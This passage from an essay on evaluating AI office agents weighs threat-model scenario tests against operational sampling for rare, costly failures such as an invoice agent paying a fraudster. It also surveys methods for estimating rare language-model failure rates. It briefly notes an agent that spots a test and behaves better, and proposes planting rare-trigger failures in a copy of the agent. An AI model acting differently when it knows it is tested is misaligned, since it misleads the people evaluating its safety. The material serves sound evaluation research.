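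Other evidence can raise these odds, but not by much. If a company's methods have produced nine satisfactory systems in nine attempts, the same kind of calculation gives the tenth a 10 in 11 chance of being satisfactory. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers could not validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought this conclusion still held, although cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. They argued that with longer tests, more of the doubt concerns whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

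An office agent doesn't have to be as reliable as flight controls. But if a company's agents handle a million sessions a day, a failure that occurs once in five million sessions will happen about every five days, even if most of the company's customers never encounter it.

### A trigger that occurs once in a million sessions

Suppose a software company sells the invoice agent to many small firms. In one session in a million, a thief writes from a real supplier's mailbox, quotes months of genuine correspondence, and asks for the whole balance in payments just under £2,000. The agent complies one time in five and empties the account. This failure occurs once in 5 million sessions and costs a firm £50,000.

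The agent also has a mild failure that nobody put in the threat model. Once in 500 sessions, it overlooks a discount for early payment, which costs £5.

| | Emptied account | Missed discount |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 5 million sessions | 1 in 500 sessions |
| Average loss per session | 1p | 1p |
| Chance that 100,000 sampled sessions include it | 2% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that 20 runs of the thief scenario include it | 99% | 4% at most |

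The 2% is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the 99% is 1 − 0.8²⁰. To have a 95% chance of finding the emptied account by sampling, the company would need about 15 million sessions, which would take more than 28 years of computing at a minute each. The 4% assumes that discounts occur as often in the thief scenario as in real work and that the oracle checks for them; an oracle that checks only for stolen money would never report them.

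The two failures cost the same on average, but customers can absorb a £5 loss and may not survive one of £50,000. This difference is the best reason to write tests from a threat model, even if its list of threats is poor. If the company's analysts have more than a 2% chance of listing the thief in the mailbox, their twenty runs are more likely to expose the failure than 100,000 sampled sessions. The joinery firm discussed this thief and dismissed him as too unlikely, but his being unlikely is a reason to write a scenario test for him, provided the possible loss is large.

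A scenario test can also support claims about rare failures that sampling can't. Suppose the company improves the agent and then sees 300 clean runs with the thief. By the rule of three, the agent gives in to him less than 1% of the time. If he appears in one session in a million, he succeeds in fewer than one session in 100 million. Sampling alone would take 300 million clean sessions to establish that.

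The claim covers only this thief's route, and it depends on a reliable estimate of how often such thieves appear. Field data can help with that estimate even if no account has been emptied, because triggers are more common than failures. Logs of 10 million sessions should contain about ten such thieves, and banks may have their own figures.

The runs must also be realistic. If the agent recognises the scenario as a test and gives in only one time in a hundred, the chance that twenty runs reveal the failure drops from 99% to 18%. An unconvincing thief in the scenario might therefore lead the company to conclude wrongly that the agent is safe.

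### When hunting for faults does little good

Hunting for faults can also waste a testing budget. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compared fault hunting with operational testing, in which testers sample from the mix of situations expected in real use. They judged each method by how often the software would still fail after programmers fixed every failure the tests revealed.

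Suppose one fault causes a failure in a fraction *q* of real uses, and each test designed to find faults has a chance *d* of exposing it. After *T* tests, the expected failure rate is:

- with fault-hunting, *q* × (1 − *d*)ᵀ
- with operational testing, *q* × (1 − *q*)ᵀ

Fault-hunting is better if *d* is greater than *q*. For the emptied account, *d* is one in five and *q* is one in 5 million, so each scenario run is a million times as likely to expose the failure as a sampled session. Even if a scenario run cost a thousand times as much to write and check, scenario runs would still expose the failure a thousand times as often for the same money.

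When a program has several faults, a tester can keep finding them without making the program much more reliable. Frankl and colleagues imagined a program with one fault that causes a failure in 1% of uses and five that each cause a failure in 0.1%. The programmers want to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less, and can run only six tests.

A fault-hunter runs one test in each of six areas, five containing a small fault and one a large fault. Her test has a 50% chance of exposing each small fault, 500 times its rate in real use, but only a 1% chance of exposing the large one. She finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for operational testing, but reaches the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8%. Reaching the target requires exposing either the large fault or all five small ones, and only one of her tests can expose the large fault, while any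 of the operational tester's six tests can.

Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing problems that hardly ever matter. A security consultant might find fifty ways to deceive the invoice agent, each of which would occur once in 100 million sessions. Fixing all fifty would prevent one failure in every 2 million sessions, but the agent would still miss a discount once in every 500 sessions.

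Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In another of their examples, fault-hunting is slightly ahead after 400 tests, but operational testing catches up at about 1,300. After 10,000, the operationally tested program fails less than half as often as the fault-hunted one. By then the fault-hunter has removed the one large fault she was good at finding and has little chance of exposing the rest.

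These results cover how often software fails, not how much harm the failures do. By frequency alone, the missed discount matters 10,000 times as much as the emptied account. Frankl and colleagues note that one could apply their model separately to each level of severity. A developer should do so, because sampling can be better for mild failures and scenario tests for severe ones. They consider fault-hunting the only method with some hope of improving software that already fails extremely rarely. It still can't show how reliable the software has become, since the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

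### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Researchers have recently found ways to estimate rare failure rates with far fewer runs. Most of these methods estimate how often a model would respond badly if it received the same input many times.

Checking only one answer per request can miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

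Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid sampling so many answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then weighted each answer to correct for the change. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model as in the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each has this weight, together they count as 0.05 of an answer, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about that size with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling.

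Reichherzer and colleagues start with a model whose safety training has made some failure rare. They reverse the training's effect until the failure is common, measure the rate there, and work back to the original rate. One of their models has to compare two secret codes without the time taken revealing anything about them, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. Two thousand runs usually contain no failure. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, their method can estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also work back from a less safe version of the model.

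Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They used small models and events with known probabilities, such as a particular token appearing. For the rarest events in one setting, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These estimates are rough, but good enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion failure from a one-in-a-million failure.

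These methods are harder to apply to an agent's work because the correction multiplies a ratio for every token, so small errors can accumulate over a long session until a few runs dominate the estimate. They also require access to the model's probabilities, which its developer has but the joinery firm probably doesn't.

A rare failure may also come from a rare input, as with the thief. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test input is to produce a given behaviour, even if it hasn't yet. They plot the ten highest estimates against their rarity, on a scale where the points usually fall near a straight line, and extend the line to inputs too rare to appear in the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

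This forecast works if the riskiest inputs in real use are more extreme versions of those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be much too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven models tested. The thief is an input of this rare kind, so the agent's responses to 100,000 honest suppliers may not indicate how it would treat him.

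Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its common behaviour better predicts its rare behaviour. In two experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 without making the models riskier. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for the more ambitious goal of estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it.

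All the working methods need a definition of the failure before they can estimate its rate. They make it much easier to check an item on a threat model, but they can't find the items it is missing. The company would learn nothing about missed discounts by forecasting how often the agent empties an account.

### Turning incidents into tests

Developers can combine the methods by writing a permanent test for each failure found through sampling, red teaming or an incident. The test recreates the conditions that trigger the failure, so nobody has to wait for it to recur.

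Tests that only repeat the last incident can miss related failures. If the joinery firm tests only for unpaid wages on the last Monday of the month, it could miss an unpaid tax bill in January. The firm should vary the bill, the date and the amount, and keep some variations out of training. If a developer trains the agent on every version of a test, the agent's score may improve only because it has learned the test.

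A company's own incidents are also a biased guide to severe failures. The joinery firm uses its agent about fifty times a year, so it would expect to see its account emptied once in 100,000 years. A test suite built only from the firm's own incidents would consist mostly of missed discounts. To cover severe failures, the firm also needs tests based on other companies' incidents and on failures it can imagine.

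The car industry standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken, as when software misinterprets what a sensor detects. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios directly. They must also argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, using evidence such as long road trials and randomised simulation. After release, they keep looking for new hazardous scenarios so that they can test those directly too.

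An agent developer could make the same two arguments separately. She would present her 300 scenario runs as evidence about the thief. For failures nobody has listed, if she decided to tolerate one serious failure in 10,000 sessions, she would need about 30,000 sessions of realistic work without a serious failure. A single pass rate for all the runs would hide which argument was weak.

The July 2025 version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for both approaches. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, and signing is voluntary. Signatories commit to evaluating the systemic risks they have identified and to running open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. They also commit to reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The first report of a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days of the company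 learning that its model was involved. By comparison, OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach to tell Australia about it.

A regulator could help other developers write tests by publishing what triggered a failure and the type of harm it caused, without naming the victims or including details an attacker would need.

### The missing experiment

None of this establishes how many serious failures a threat-model suite misses that another method would find for the same money. Frankl and colleagues thought it prohibitively expensive to run full testing campaigns side by side and measure the resulting reliability. An experiment on one office agent could be much smaller:

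1. **Freeze the starting point.** The software company selects one version of the invoice agent and deposits its documentation and threat model with an outside body. Nobody may change them.
2. **Give each method the same budget.** Five teams write tests from the threat model, five use fuzzing, five do open-ended red teaming and five replay records from an earlier version. Each team gets £20,000 for wages, computing and checking false alarms, or £400,000 in all. Using several teams per method helps to separate the method from the skill of the people.
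3. **Reproduce the finds.** An independent laboratory reruns each reported failure and discards those it can't reproduce.
4. **Classify them blind.** An editor rewrites the finds in a common format that conceals the method. Assessors group duplicates and rate the worst plausible harm. Other assessors, who haven't seen the finds, apply the thirty-test criterion for unmodelled failures to the frozen threat model.
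5. **Collect field data.** For a year after release, investigators who don't know the finds search the logs of 2,000 consenting firms and interview their staff, instead of relying on complaints.
6. **Compare.** The main result is the share of serious field failures that each method had found beforehand, counted separately for modelled and unmodelled ones.

Williams and colleagues have shown that a developer can commit to its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but a fair comparison of methods would be new.

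Repairs would complicate the comparison. The company can't leave a serious flaw in the agent for the sake of research, but if it repairs the flaw, the failure won't appear in the field data and the method that found it will get no credit. The company could release a repaired agent and run the frozen version, with its payments and emails blocked, alongside it on copies of the same sessions. The copies would diverge from the real sessions once the two versions made different choices, so this would work best for failures that happen early in a session.

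The number of failures matters too. If the investigators find only 20 serious ones, and one method caught 12 while another caught 8, the difference could easily be chance. A 60 to 40 split among 100 failures would be much harder to dismiss as chance.

Even then, the experiment would provide little evidence about the rarest failures. Two thousand firms with fifty sessions each would produce 100,000 sessions in a year, with a 2% chance that at least one would empty an account. The organisers could therefore train a few severe failures with rare triggers into a second copy of the agent and see which teams find them. Whoever chose those failures would be writing their own threat model, so they should take them from incidents that other companies disclosed after the freeze, once the teams had finished their tests.
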